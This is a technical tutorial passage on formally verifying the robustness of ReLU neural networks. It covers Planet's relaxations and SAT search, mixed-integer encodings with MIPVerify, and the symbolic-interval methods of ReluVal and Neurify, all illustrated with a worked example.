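Replacing every ReLU with its triangle does not give the best linear relaxation of the whole network, even though the triangle is the best one for a single ReLU. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, spent more than 22 CPU-years computing the best robustness bounds that relaxing each layer separately can give. Attacks found misclassified inputs only at distances 1.5 to 5 times the radius these bounds could prove. The relaxation alone was not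 enough to determine whether the networks were robust at radii between the two. Splitting a neuron helps because an exact line replaces its triangle in each phase.

A single neuron also has a tighter relaxation if the constraints refer to its inputs instead of only their weighted sum. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs in [−1, 1], the triangle allows an output d of up to 1 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where the sum is 0. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) derives constraints that here include d ≤ x₁ + 1 and d ≤ x₂ + 1, which force d to be 0 at that point. A neuron may need exponentially many such constraints, but an algorithm can find a violated one in linear time and add only those it needs.

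### Max-pooling

Image classifiers often contain max-pooling nodes, which output the largest of their inputs. Reluplex can handle these nodes only after they are rewritten using ReLUs, for example as max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + q, which adds neurons to the search. Planet handles a max-pooling node directly, with one phase for each input that could be the largest.

For inputs c₁, …, c_k with lower bounds l₁, …, l_k, the relaxation requires d ≥ cᵢ for every i, together with

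d ≤ Σ cᵢ − Σ lᵢ + max lᵢ.

To see why the upper limit is valid, suppose c_j is the largest input, so d = c_j. Every other input is at least its own lower bound, so Σ cᵢ ≥ d + Σ lᵢ − l_j. Replacing l_j with the largest lower bound can only weaken this inequality.

Salman and colleagues point out that these are not the tightest possible linear constraints, although Ehlers describes them that way. Suppose c₁ lies in [0, 2] and c₂ in [0, 1]. At c₁ = c₂ = 1, Planet's limit allows an output of 2. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) gives a limit that also uses the inputs' upper bounds, here d ≤ 1 + c₁/2, which allows only 1.5.

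### Tightening with the property included

Planet starts from interval bounds and builds the relaxation of the whole network. It then adds the constraints that describe a violation and solves two LPs for each node to find its minimum and maximum values. These values replace the old bounds and shrink the triangles, so another round can tighten the bounds further. Planet stops when the total change in a round falls below 1.0, or after 5,000 updates if every node has had at least three.

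Including the violation makes a large difference in the running example. The constraint f ≤ −0.1 requires max(0, x) − (x + 1)/4 ≤ −0.1, which is possible only for x between −0.6 and 0.2. Two facts about neuron c follow:

- Its pre-activation x − 0.5 is at most −0.3, so c must be inactive.
- As in the Reluplex proof, its output is at least 0.1, so c must be active.

Neither phase is possible for c, so no violation exists and the property holds. Planet needs no search here, and the result is the same for either phase of a. The bounds from this step apply only to inputs that might violate the property, so a user cannot reuse them for a different property of the same network.

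The LPs take far longer than interval arithmetic. Liu and colleagues compared several bounding methods on a digit classifier with ten hidden layers of 20 neurons, using simplified implementations written for teaching. Planet's method gave the tightest bounds but took 30 seconds, compared with 97 microseconds for interval arithmetic. Starting from tighter initial bounds cut the time to 22 seconds, perhaps because fewer neurons were unstable at the start, but did not change the final bounds.

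### The search over phases

If tightening does not settle the question, the SAT solver takes over. It works with clauses, which are lists of true/false statements of which at least one must hold. For each ReLU, Planet creates the statements "active" and "inactive" and adds clauses that make exactly one of them true. Max-pooling nodes get one statement per input. The search then repeats these steps:

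1. **Propagate clauses.** If all but one of the statements in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. SAT solvers call this unit propagation.
2. **Infer phases from bounds.** Planet passes interval bounds through the network under the phases chosen so far. If this settles more phases, it returns to step 1.
3. **Check feasibility.** An LP solver tests whether the relaxation, the violation and the chosen phases are compatible. Neurons with a chosen phase have exact constraints, while the others keep their triangles.
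4. **Learn or branch.** If the LP has no solution, Planet adds a clause that forbids the combination and goes back. If it has one and some phases are still open, the SAT solver chooses another phase.

Step 2 takes time proportional to the size of the network, much less than solving an LP takes. Ehlers gives the example of a max-pooling node m fed by two ReLUs, r₁ with output in [0, 1.5] and r₂ with output in [0.1, 2]. If the solver makes r₁ inactive, r₁ outputs 0, so r₂ must supply the maximum. The inference also works backwards. If m must output at least 0.5 and r₁ is inactive, r₂ has to be active.

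The search ends with UNSAT when the clauses contradict each other. It ends with SAT when every node has a phase and the LP still has a solution. At that point no triangles remain, so the solution gives the values the network computes on an actual input.

Planet does not test candidate inputs during its search, which makes it slow to find counterexamples. Bunel and colleagues ran it on 188 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit, and it solved none of those that had a counterexample.

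Liu and colleagues' simplified version of Planet skips the early feasibility checks and tests only complete assignments. It timed out after 24 hours on a reduced version of ACAS Xu property 10, which their version of Reluplex proved in 49 minutes. Their Planet code also differs from the original in other ways, so this result alone does not show how much the early checks help.

### Shorter conflict clauses

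When the LP has no solution, the simplest conflict clause forbids the exact combination of phases chosen so far. If only three of 40 chosen phases cause the contradiction, the solver can still choose those three again with a different combination of the other 37. A clause that forbids only the combination of those three rules out far more of the search space.

Planet looks for such a clause by elastic filtering, a method that Chinneck and Dravnieks published in 1991. For each chosen phase, it adds a slack variable that measures how far a solution violates that phase's constraints. It then solves an LP that minimizes the weighted sum of the slacks. Planet fixes the largest slack at 0, which enforces that phase, and solves the LP again. It repeats this until the LP has no solution. The phases enforced by then are contradictory even without the others, so the clause contains only those.

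The running example shows this effect if we skip the tightening step. Suppose the solver has made a inactive and c active while looking for an input with f ≤ −0.1. The LP has no solution, and the simplest clause would forbid only this pair. With slacks of equal weight, the best solution has x = 0, a slack of 0 for a and a slack of 0.6 for c. When Planet makes c strict, the LP immediately has no solution, so the clause is just "c is not active". The solver then has to make c inactive, but this gives f = d_a ≥ 0, which is also a contradiction. The resulting clause, "c is not inactive", completes the proof without Planet having to try a as active.

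Each round requires solving another LP, and choosing the largest slack does not guarantee the shortest clause. Ehlers reports that the clauses were nevertheless much shorter than without filtering. Later verifiers also learn from failed subproblems. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) names two components that do this: PICID in Marabou and BICCOS in α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors.

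### Learning from LPs that have a solution

An LP that only tests feasibility can return any feasible solution. Planet instead looks for one with small outputs at the undecided ReLUs, by minimising the sum of those outputs plus a tenth of the sum of the outputs at undecided max-pooling nodes. Ehlers prints this objective with minus signs, which favours small outputs only if the solver maximises it.

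Minimising the neurons' outputs pushes each neuron towards the lower edges of its triangle, where d = max(0, z), as in a real ReLU. Often many neurons reach these edges, and their phases are then compatible with the phases already chosen, at least in the relaxation. Planet stores the combined phases and skips the LP if the SAT solver later reaches a subset of them.

A positive minimum also proves that at least one undecided ReLU must be active, because if all of them were inactive, their outputs would all be 0. Planet adds this as a clause, provided that the values at the max-pooling nodes are valid. In the running example with f ≤ −0.1, the minimum of d_a + d_c is 0.1, so a and c cannot both be inactive.

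### The vehicle-collision experiment

Ehlers built Planet on the SAT solver Minisat and the LP solver GLPK, which Reluplex also used. He first tested it on a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Its six inputs describe the vehicles' relative position, the speed and direction of one vehicle, and how fast each is turning. The network has 40 linear nodes, a max-pooling layer with four inputs per node, 19 ReLUs and two ReLU outputs.

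For each of 100 situations, Ehlers searched for the largest ε such that changing every input by up to ε left the prediction unchanged. Halving the interval from 0 to 0.05 five times located this value to within 0.002 and took 500 queries in total. Each query was limited to one hour on a laptop processor. Ehlers compared Planet with Gurobi and the SMT solver Yices, and ran those two with and without Planet's linear constraints.

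Without the constraints, the general solvers Yices and Gurobi were both too slow for practical use. With them, Yices was faster but still slower than Planet, while Gurobi was somewhat faster than Planet in most cases. These times include computing the constraints. Yices was at a disadvantage because it used exact arithmetic.

The result suggests that the bounds contributed more than the custom search. Gurobi is not designed for neural networks and does its own branching, yet it outperformed Planet when given the same relaxation. The experiment does not fully separate the two effects, because Planet spent most of its time in GLPK, which is slower than Gurobi's LP solver. A version of Planet built on Gurobi might have outperformed Gurobi alone. In practice, adding good bounds to a general solver can achieve much of what a specialised search does.

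The queries were also fairly easy. When Bunel and colleagues reran all 500 on a faster machine, most of the solvers they tested, including Reluplex and Planet, finished each query within about ten seconds. The network is shallow, so this experiment provides little evidence of how well the relaxation works over many layers.

### Handwritten digits

The second experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The classifier was a simplified LeNet with 95% accuracy, made up of a convolutional layer, 48 max-pooling nodes with 16 inputs each, and 18 ReLUs. Ehlers gives the number of phase combinations as 2¹⁶², but these layer sizes imply 16⁴⁸ · 2¹⁸, or 2²¹⁰.

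Several queries tested whether a small change could make the network classify a particular image of a 3 as a 4. Others tested whether any image could make the score for 2 exceed every other score by a given margin.

| Query | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 becomes 4, each pixel changed by up to 8% | impossible | 1 min 47 s |
| 3 becomes 4, each pixel changed by up to 12% | unknown | timed out after 4 h |
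| 3 becomes 4, smooth noise | impossible | 9 min 2 s |
| Image of a 2 with margin 20 | found | 4 min 25 s |
| Image of a 2 with margin 30 | found | 32 min 35 s |
| Image of a 2 with margin 35 | unknown | timed out after 4 h |
| Image of a 2 with margin 50 | impossible | 4 min 41 s |

The noise queries left the pixels near the border unchanged. They were narrower than full robustness queries because they excluded only one of the nine wrong labels. In the smooth-noise query, individual pixels could change a lot, but the changes to neighbouring pixels could differ by at most 5%. Planet can express this limit directly because it accepts any linear constraint on the inputs. The limit ruled out enough images to make the proof feasible.

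As with Reluplex, queries near the boundary between true and false were the hardest. Planet quickly proved a margin of 50 impossible, but neither Planet nor Gurobi with Planet's constraints could settle the query for a margin of 35. In the 12% noise query, the conflict clauses were long, a sign that contradictions appeared only after the solver had fixed many phases.

Ehlers calls the method "quite fragile" on difficult properties and notes that it has no specialised rule for choosing which neuron to split. Planet also keeps the triangles it built before the search, even though each chosen phase could narrow the bounds of other neurons and so shrink their triangles. Recomputing the triangles would require many more LPs, and even the initial ones were too slow for larger networks. On the original LeNet, the LP for a single bound took more than 30 minutes, and Planet needs at least two LPs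 per node before the search begins.

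## Mixed-integer encodings: handing the case split to a general solver

Given Planet's linear constraints, Gurobi was faster than Planet on most of Ehlers' collision queries. This suggests a simpler design, in which a user writes the whole problem as a mixed-integer program, with a 0/1 variable for each undecided phase, and leaves the splitting to a general solver instead of building a special search for ReLUs. Several groups did this in 2017. Their encodings are nearly identical, and the quality of the bounds l and u largely determines whether the solver finishes.

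### The big-M encoding

As before, let an unstable neuron have pre-activation z, bounds l < 0 < u and output d. A new variable t is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. Four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly:

- d ≥ 0
- d ≥ z
- d ≤ u · t
- d ≤ z − l(1 − t)

If t = 0, the inequality d ≤ u · t forces the output to 0, and d ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. If t = 1, the last inequality becomes d ≤ z, so d equals z, and d ≥ 0 requires z ≥ 0. In each case the other upper bound on d excludes nothing. "Big-M" refers to switching a constraint off with a sufficiently large constant M. Here the constants are u and −l.

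A MIP solver first lets every t take any value from 0 to 1. This leaves an ordinary LP, whose solution gives a lower bound on the objective, called the root bound. If that bound is too weak, the solver branches on a t with a fractional value, creating one subproblem with t = 0 and one with t = 1, which is the same as splitting a neuron. It then repeats the process on both subproblems.

Eliminating t shows how tight the LP is. The third inequality gives t ≥ d/u, and the fourth gives t ≤ (z − l − d)/(−l). A suitable t exists only if

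d/u ≤ (z − l − d)/(−l), which simplifies to d ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the upper side of the triangle relaxation. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that relaxing t gives exactly Planet's constraints. A loose l or u raises the triangle's upper side, which weakens the root bound. It also weakens later steps, because unsplit neurons keep their loose triangles unless the solver recomputes their bounds.

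### One branch on the running example

For f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) on [−1, 1], the triangles gave a lower bound of −0.25, so that is the root bound here. The LP reaches it at x = 0, where neuron c has an output of 0.25 and its variable t equals 0.5. The solver branches on c:

- With c inactive, f is just the output of a, so f ≥ 0.
- With c active, its output is x − 0.5. The output of a is at least x, so f ≥ 0.5.

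Both bounds are above −0.1, which proves the property with two cases instead of four.

Many early encodings used a single constant M in place of both u and −l. The upper limit on the output then becomes (z + M)/2. The root bound depends heavily on the constants for c:

| Constants for neuron c | Upper limit on its output | Root bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| l = −1.5, u = 0.5 | (x + 1)/4 | −0.25 |
| M = 1.5 | (x + 1)/2 | −0.5 |
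| M = 1,000 | (x + 999.5)/2 | −499.75 |

One branch settles this tiny example even with M = 1,000, but in a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, the solver would have to branch on many of them before the bound became useful. This helps explain Gurobi's timeouts in the Reluplex comparison, where every ReLU had the same very large constant.

Neuron a needed no branch because f adds its output. Minimising f pushes that output down to max(0, x), where the relaxation is exact. In *SART*, Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) generalise this into an encoding that needs about half as many 0/1 variables in the last hidden layer. They prove that earlier layers allow no such saving unless P = NP. The encoding still helps throughout the network, because their verifier treats each layer as the last one while computing that layer's bounds. They report up to 22% fewer timeouts than Tjeng and colleagues' verifier,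 MIPVerify.

### How much time to spend on bounds

A user can compute l and u by interval arithmetic, by solving LPs over the relaxed earlier layers (much as Planet does), or by solving small MIPs. The MIPs keep the 0/1 variables of the earlier layers, so they give the tightest bounds but can take exponential time.

Tjeng and colleagues combine the first two in a method they call progressive bounds tightening. They compute interval bounds for every neuron, then solve LPs only for neurons where those bounds leave the sign of z undetermined. Once a neuron is known to be active or inactive, its encoding is exact without a 0/1 variable, so tighter bounds would not improve it. When the inputs vary independently, the first hidden layer needs no LPs because its interval bounds are already exact.

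Two 2017 papers use the third option. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) solves small MIPs over a few preceding layers, while *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti and Jo, 2017) includes all earlier layers but sets a time limit. Cheng and colleagues state that such bounds are correct only if the solver finishes. Tjeng and colleagues disagree, because a solver that stops early while maximising z can still report a proven upper limit, which is a valid u. The largest z found so far is not a safe substitute for this limit, since the true maximum may be higher and a u that is too small can exclude real counterexamples.

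Bounds that hold for all possible images can be reused for every query on the network, whereas bounds for the small region around one image must be recomputed for each query but fix far more neurons. These local bounds can also rule out wrong labels. If a label's highest possible score is below another label's lowest, the network cannot predict it anywhere in the region, so the encoding can omit it.

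Another option is to strengthen the encoding of each neuron. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2019) gives the tightest possible encoding for a single ReLU, using one 0/1 variable but exponentially many inequalities. However, a larger formulation can make each LP slower to solve even when it shrinks the search tree, as *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) notes.

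### Feasibility or the smallest change

A robustness query can take two forms. In a feasibility query, the user fixes ε and asks whether any allowed input changes the label. The solver can stop at the first counterexample. In an optimisation query, the solver minimises ε, subject to ε ≥ x′ − x and ε ≥ x − x′ for each pixel, where x′ is the changed value. The result is the distance to the nearest misclassified image, which is more informative about the network but takes more computation. The bounds l and u must also hold for every change the search might cover, which leaves more neurons unstable.

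Cheng and colleagues reduce this computation by first finding an adversarial input, a slightly changed input that the network misclassifies. The smallest change that causes a misclassification can be no larger than this one, so the solver can ignore larger changes. A user can also repeat the feasibility query with different values of ε, as Ehlers did with Planet.

When a feasibility query has a constant objective, the solver has no improving bound to report. Minimising the margin between the correct label and a wrong one answers the same question and lets the user see whether the search is making progress.

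### The other encodings of 2017

Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, encoded the question of whether a network can produce a given set of outputs. They used a single large M but added a safeguard against rounding errors, which might otherwise make the solver report reachable outputs as unreachable. Each layer may deviate slightly from its equations, and the solver minimises the total deviation, which must stay below a small tolerance. On a controller that balances a pole on a cart, the method took under a second to find a state in which the controller pushed the wrong way.

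The number of binary variables alone is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty. Their largest problem had 526 and took 40 seconds, while a control problem with 192 took 47. The larger problem was easy in other respects: it had a single hidden layer, all but 50 of its 1,000 inputs were fixed, and a solution was known to exist.

Cheng and colleagues derived M from interval arithmetic and set the solver to branch on early layers first, because those neurons influence all later ones. On digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons, this branching order and the small MIPs together cut one proof from more than an hour to 54 seconds. They also slowed several easy queries, including one counterexample that took 261 seconds with interval bounds alone and 3,198 seconds with both additions. Interval bounds alone gave mixed results compared with a fixed M of 10,000.

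A single optimisation MIP can compute a network's output range but is often slow, so Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, alternated local search with a series of feasibility MIPs. Their tool, Sherlock, follows the gradient to a local optimum and then uses the MIP solver to check whether any input improves on it by at least 0.001. If so, Sherlock continues from that input; if not, the range is proved to within 0.001. On the running example, a search from x = 0.3 would descend to f = 0, and one infeasible MIP would confirm the minimum.

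Sherlock took under ten minutes on a trained network with two inputs and 1,500 neurons, while Reluplex timed out after an hour. On random networks with ten inputs and 250 neurons, half of whose weights were zero, it solved none of 100 within 20 minutes. Reluplex was at a disadvantage in these tests because it does not compute ranges and had to answer a series of narrower queries.

### MIPVerify

Tjeng and colleagues posted their paper in 2017 and published it in 2019. Their verifier, MIPVerify, combines separate values for l and u, progressive tightening, and bounds for the region around each image. They tested it on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using Gurobi on eight processor cores with a limit of 20 minutes per image. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

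In the table, "LP" training minimises a bound on the worst-case loss, computed with a linear program. "SDP" training does the same with a semidefinite program. "Adversarial" training trains the network on images that an attack has changed.

| Network | Training | ε | Unstable ReLUs (average) | Images undecided | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | LP | 0.1 | 121 of 4,804 | none | 3.5 |
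| MNIST, small convolutional | adversarial | 0.1 | 546 of 4,804 | 3.00% | 135.7 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | LP | 0.1 | 312 of 48,064 | 0.01% | 46.3 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 200 | adversarial | 0.1 | 55 of 400 | none | 3.7 |
| MNIST, 1 layer of 500 | SDP | 0.1 | 298 of 500 | 16.45% | 312.4 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | LP | 0.4 | 173 of 4,804 | none | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | LP | 2/255 | 371 of 6,244 | 0.36% | 22.4 |
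| CIFAR-10, residual | LP | 8/255 | 1,906 of 107,496 | 0.31% | 15.2 |

For the first network, MIPVerify gave a definite answer for every test image and found that exactly 4.38% were misclassified or could be made so within ε = 0.1. A strong gradient-based attack had found 4.11%, and the best earlier proofs had only shown that the figure was at most 5.82%. At ε = 0.4, the attack found 39% and the true figure was 49%, so testing by attack alone would have considerably overstated that network's robustness.

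The residual network was far larger than any that complete verifiers had handled before, but it misclassifies 73% of the CIFAR-10 images even when they are unperturbed. Those images need no search, so the small share of undecided images is weaker evidence of the verifier's ability than it seems.

Robust training made much of this possible. The networks in the first two rows have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one has 4.5 times as many unstable neurons and took nearly 40 times as long to verify. The benefit also depends on the ε used in training. For the network trained with LP bounds at ε = 0.1, the number of unstable neurons rises sharply once the ε being verified exceeds 0.102. Verifying an ordinary network, or a robust one at a larger ε than it was trained for, is likely to take much longer.

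Tjeng and colleagues also removed one feature at a time on the first network:

| Version | Computing bounds (s) | Solving the MIP (s) | Average subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MIPVerify | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.9 |
| LPs for every bound, no interval step | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.9 |
| Bounds for all images instead of one region | 1.49, plus 3,593 once | 56.47 | 650 |
| One M instead of separate l and u | 4,465 | 133 | 1,279 |

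Bunel and colleagues describe the bounds in the single-M encoding as only slightly worse, but here the encoding made the whole process 1,300 times slower. Most of the extra time went into computing bounds, probably because looser bounds in one layer leave more neurons unstable in the next, and each of those needs its own LPs. On this network, MIPVerify succeeded mainly by making the case split unnecessary. The full version spent 98% of its time on bounds, and the solver did not branch for over 95% of the images.

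On small digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, MIPVerify, found the smallest adversarial change two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. They took the Reluplex times from another paper instead of rerunning Reluplex. The solver may also account for part of the gap. When they replaced Gurobi with GLPK, which Reluplex uses, MIPVerify took ten times as long on the first network in the table and left almost 4% of the images undecided.

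### Signs of a failing run

Before the search starts, a large number of unstable neurons and a root bound far below the required value are both signs that the solver may time out. During the search, the clearest sign is a tree that keeps growing while the bound barely improves. For example, 60% of the neurons in the SDP-trained network were unstable, and a tenth of the images led to more than 17,000 subproblems. MIPVerify timed out on 372 images that an incomplete verifier designed for that network proved robust, so a different relaxation can succeed where more branching does not.

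Fischetti and Jo measured the effect of tightening on five small digit classifiers. In each run, the solver had 300 seconds to search for the smallest change to an image that would make the network classify one digit as another. The gap is the percentage difference between the best solution found and the proven bound.

| Hidden ReLUs | Solved without tightening | Gap | Solved with tightening | Gap |
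|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 48, in 6 layers | 97% | 0.2% | 100% | 0 |
| 46, in 4 layers | 64% | 11.6% | 100% | 0 |
| 54 | 24% | 38.1% | 98% | 0.7% |
| 70 | 7% | 71.8% | 67% | 11.4% |

Without tightening, the solver explored an average of 194,000 subproblems on the largest network and still left a gap of 72%. The run times exclude tightening, which could take up to five minutes per bound. Tightening is most useful when many queries can share the same bounds.

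If a run stalls, the user can tighten the bounds, divide the input region or change the network. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first-layer weights and 25% of the second-layer weights in the SDP-trained network to zero. Timeouts fell from 16% to 3%, while the error on unchanged images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The proofs apply only to the pruned network, so the user has to deploy that one.

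### MIP in current verifiers

MIP solvers now mostly serve as components of larger tools. The developers of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, report using a MIP formulation for smaller networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The formulation's bounds l and u come from α-CROWN, which passes adjustable linear bounds through the layers on a graphics processor. The runner-up, vibecheck, also includes MIP solving, and Bright, in seventh place, can hand individual subproblems to a MIP solver.

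This arrangement avoids the step that takes the most computation in MIPVerify, which is solving what may be thousands of LPs to obtain bounds. Tjeng and colleagues had already suggested adding a bounding method whose speed and tightness fall between those of interval arithmetic and LPs. On large networks, even good bounds can leave too many unstable neurons for a general solver to handle, and each subproblem still requires an LP.

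## ReluVal and Neurify: symbolic bounds, then splits where they are loose

Symbolic interval propagation falls between interval arithmetic and linear programming in speed and in the tightness of its bounds. It writes each neuron's bounds as linear expressions in the network's inputs, so terms from different neurons can cancel, and it needs little more than matrix multiplication. A group at Columbia University built two verifiers on this method in 2018. ReluVal combines it with input splitting. Its successor, Neurify, uses tighter expressions and splits neurons instead.

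### Symbolic intervals

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) introduced ReluVal in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. For each neuron, it stores a lower and an upper expression that bound the neuron's true value. In the first layer, both expressions equal the weighted sum of the inputs. In later layers, ReluVal applies the interval rule from the first section to expressions instead of numbers. To find the smallest value of an expression over a box, ReluVal sets each input with a positive coefficient to its lower limit and each with a negative coefficient to its upper limit.

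The ReLU then changes the expressions in one of three ways:

- If the lower expression is never negative, the neuron is active and keeps both expressions.
- If the upper expression is never positive, the neuron is inactive and both expressions become 0.
- Otherwise, the lower expression becomes 0. The upper expression stays if it is never negative, and if it can be negative, ReluVal replaces it with its largest value.

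Concretization replaces an expression with a number, which discards the expression's connection to the inputs. In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) on [−1, 1], both neurons are unstable, so ReluVal replaces both upper expressions with numbers. The lower bound on f is then −0.5, the same bound that plain intervals give.

### Bisecting the inputs

If the bounds do not prove the property, ReluVal runs the network on the midpoint of the region to look for a counterexample. If the midpoint satisfies the property, ReluVal cuts the range of one input in half and repeats the process on both halves. For the property f(x) ≥ −0.1, the search runs as follows.

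| Range of x | Output of a | Output of c | Lower bound on f | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 | cut at 0 |
| [−1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | proved |
| [0, 1] | x | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 | cut at 0.5 |
| [0, 0.5] | x | 0 | 0 | proved |
| [0.5, 1] | x | x − 0.5 | 0.5 | proved |

The proof needs three pieces: [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1]. Interval arithmetic would work with the same three, but it does much worse on the property f(x) ≤ 0.6. On [0.5, 1], the symbolic bounds immediately give f = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.5 plus the width of the piece, so it would have to cut [0.5, 1] into eight pieces.

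The cuts here fall exactly where the neurons change phase. Usually they don't, so some neurons remain unstable in the pieces that contain a phase boundary. Bisection can then only make those pieces smaller until the remaining error no longer matters.

When a network has several inputs, ReluVal has to choose which one to bisect. It bounds the derivative of the output with respect to each input by working backwards through the network. An active ReLU has slope 1, an inactive one has slope 0, and an unstable one could have either, so ReluVal uses the interval [0, 1] for it. ReluVal then multiplies the largest possible absolute value of each derivative by the width of that input's range and bisects the input with the highest product.

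The same derivatives can make a cut unnecessary. If they show that the output only rises or only falls as an input grows, ReluVal checks just that input's two end values. In the running example, the derivative of f on [0, 1] lies between 0 and 1, so the minimum there is f(0) = 0 and ReluVal can skip the second cut.

### What ReluVal could and could not do

Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Reluplex on the ten ACAS Xu properties and five new ones. ReluVal was faster on all fifteen, and they report an average speedup of 200 times. It settled property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out, in about two and a half hours, but it was only about 5% faster on property 2. ReluVal checks its pieces in parallel on a multi-core server, so some of the speedup may come from the hardware.

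Of the three techniques, symbolic intervals helped most, cutting the average running time by 99.99% compared with plain intervals. Choosing the most influential input to split reduced running time by up to 96% compared with splitting the inputs in a fixed order, and the check for rising or falling outputs reduced it by about 17%.

ReluVal also rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so floating-point errors can loosen a bound but not make it false. With this safeguard, the group found that Reluplex had reported false counterexamples to property 2 on two networks that satisfy it.

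Robustness was much harder to prove for image classifiers. On a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images robust to changes of up to one grey level per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255. At two grey levels it proved only 721, and the share fell quickly as larger changes were allowed.

ReluVal's convergence proof shows that cutting every input range into N equal parts reduces the overestimation at least in proportion to 1/N. The paper's formula combines only N boxes, but covering a region with d inputs takes Nᵈ. Halving every range creates 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a digit image. ReluVal cuts only the most influential inputs, which works well when a few inputs account for most of the effect on the output, but one cut barely tightens the bounds when hundreds of pixels each have a small effect.

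### Neurify's parallel lines

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, replaced concretization with a step they call symbolic linear relaxation. For an unstable neuron with pre-activation z between l and u, Neurify uses two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

The upper line is the upper side of Planet's triangle. The lower line has the same slope but passes through the origin. Since z is a linear expression in the inputs, both bounds are too.

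The largest error of each line is −lu/(u − l). The upper line reaches it at z = 0 and the lower line at both ends of the range. The paper proves that no other straight line on the same side of the ReLU has a smaller maximum error. This doesn't guarantee the best bound on the network's output, which is why the related method CROWN chooses the slope of the lower line neuron by neuron. Liu and colleagues point out that the lower line can fall below zero, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Where the line is negative, ReluVal's constant lower bound of 0 is better.

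In the running example, a has bounds [−1, 1] and slope 1/2, and c has bounds [−1.5, 0.5] and slope 1/4. The relaxation gives

- x/2 ≤ output of a ≤ (x + 1)/2
- (x − 0.5)/4 ≤ output of c ≤ (x + 1)/4

The lower bound on f is therefore x/2 − (x + 1)/4 = (x − 1)/4, which has its minimum of −0.5 at x = −1. Planet's triangles gave a tighter bound of −0.25. The difference comes from neuron a, whose true output at x = −1 is 0. The triangle's lower bound there is also 0, but Neurify's lower bound x/2 is −0.5.

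Neurify is faster because it gets bounds for every neuron from one forward pass, without solving any LPs. The upper bound on f also improves from 1 to 0.875.

In deeper layers, a pre-activation usually has different lower and upper expressions, because earlier neurons were relaxed too. Neurify relaxes each expression over its own range. Suppose the lower expression ranges from −4 to 1 and the upper expression from −1 to 4. Using the overall range [−4, 4] for both would allow an error of up to 2, while using their separate ranges limits it to 0.8. The separate ranges are valid because the ReLU never decreases, so the ReLU of the lower expression cannot exceed the neuron's true output, and the ReLU of the upper expression cannot be less than it. An expression whose range does not cross zero needs no relaxation. It stays as it is if positive and becomes 0 if negative. The paper's appendix lists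 these cases but prints identical conditions for two of them, so it is safer to implement the rule than the printed list.

### Splitting the neurons that matter

If the bounds are too loose, Neurify starts a loop that the paper calls directed constraint refinement:

1. **Propagate.** Neurify computes the symbolic expressions for every neuron, treating neurons it has already split as exactly linear.
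2. **Solve an LP.** The constraints are the input region, the phases chosen so far and the violation. For a robustness query, the violation is that the lower expression for the correct label's score falls below the upper expression for another label's. If the LP has no solution, the subproblem is finished.
3. **Test the candidate.** Otherwise, Neurify runs the real network on the input that the LP returned. If this input violates the property, it is a counterexample.
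4. **Split.** If the candidate is a false alarm, Neurify ranks the unstable neurons by how strongly each could affect the output, using derivative bounds like ReluVal's. It splits the top one, which adds z ≤ 0 to one subproblem and z > 0 to the other, and returns to step 1 for both.

The LP in step 2 is small because Neurify's expressions refer only to the inputs. It needs no variables for neurons, whereas Planet's LP has them for every neuron.

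For the running example, the first LP looks for an x with (x − 1)/4 < −0.1. It might return x = −1, where the real network gives f = 0, so this is a false alarm. The derivatives of f with respect to the two neurons' outputs are 1 and −1, which are equally large. Suppose that Neurify splits c first:

- With c active, x is at least 0.5, and f ≥ x/2 − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 − x/2. This is never negative on [0.5, 1], so this case is proved.
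- With c inactive, x is at most 0.5, and f ≥ x/2, which is still −0.5 at x = −1. Neurify has to split a as well. If a is inactive, f = 0, and if a is active, f = x ≥ 0.

The proof has three leaves, whereas the mixed-integer program, which uses triangle relaxations, needed only two after the same first split. Recomputing a's bounds for x ≤ 0.5 would not avoid the extra split, because the lower bound would still be −1/3.

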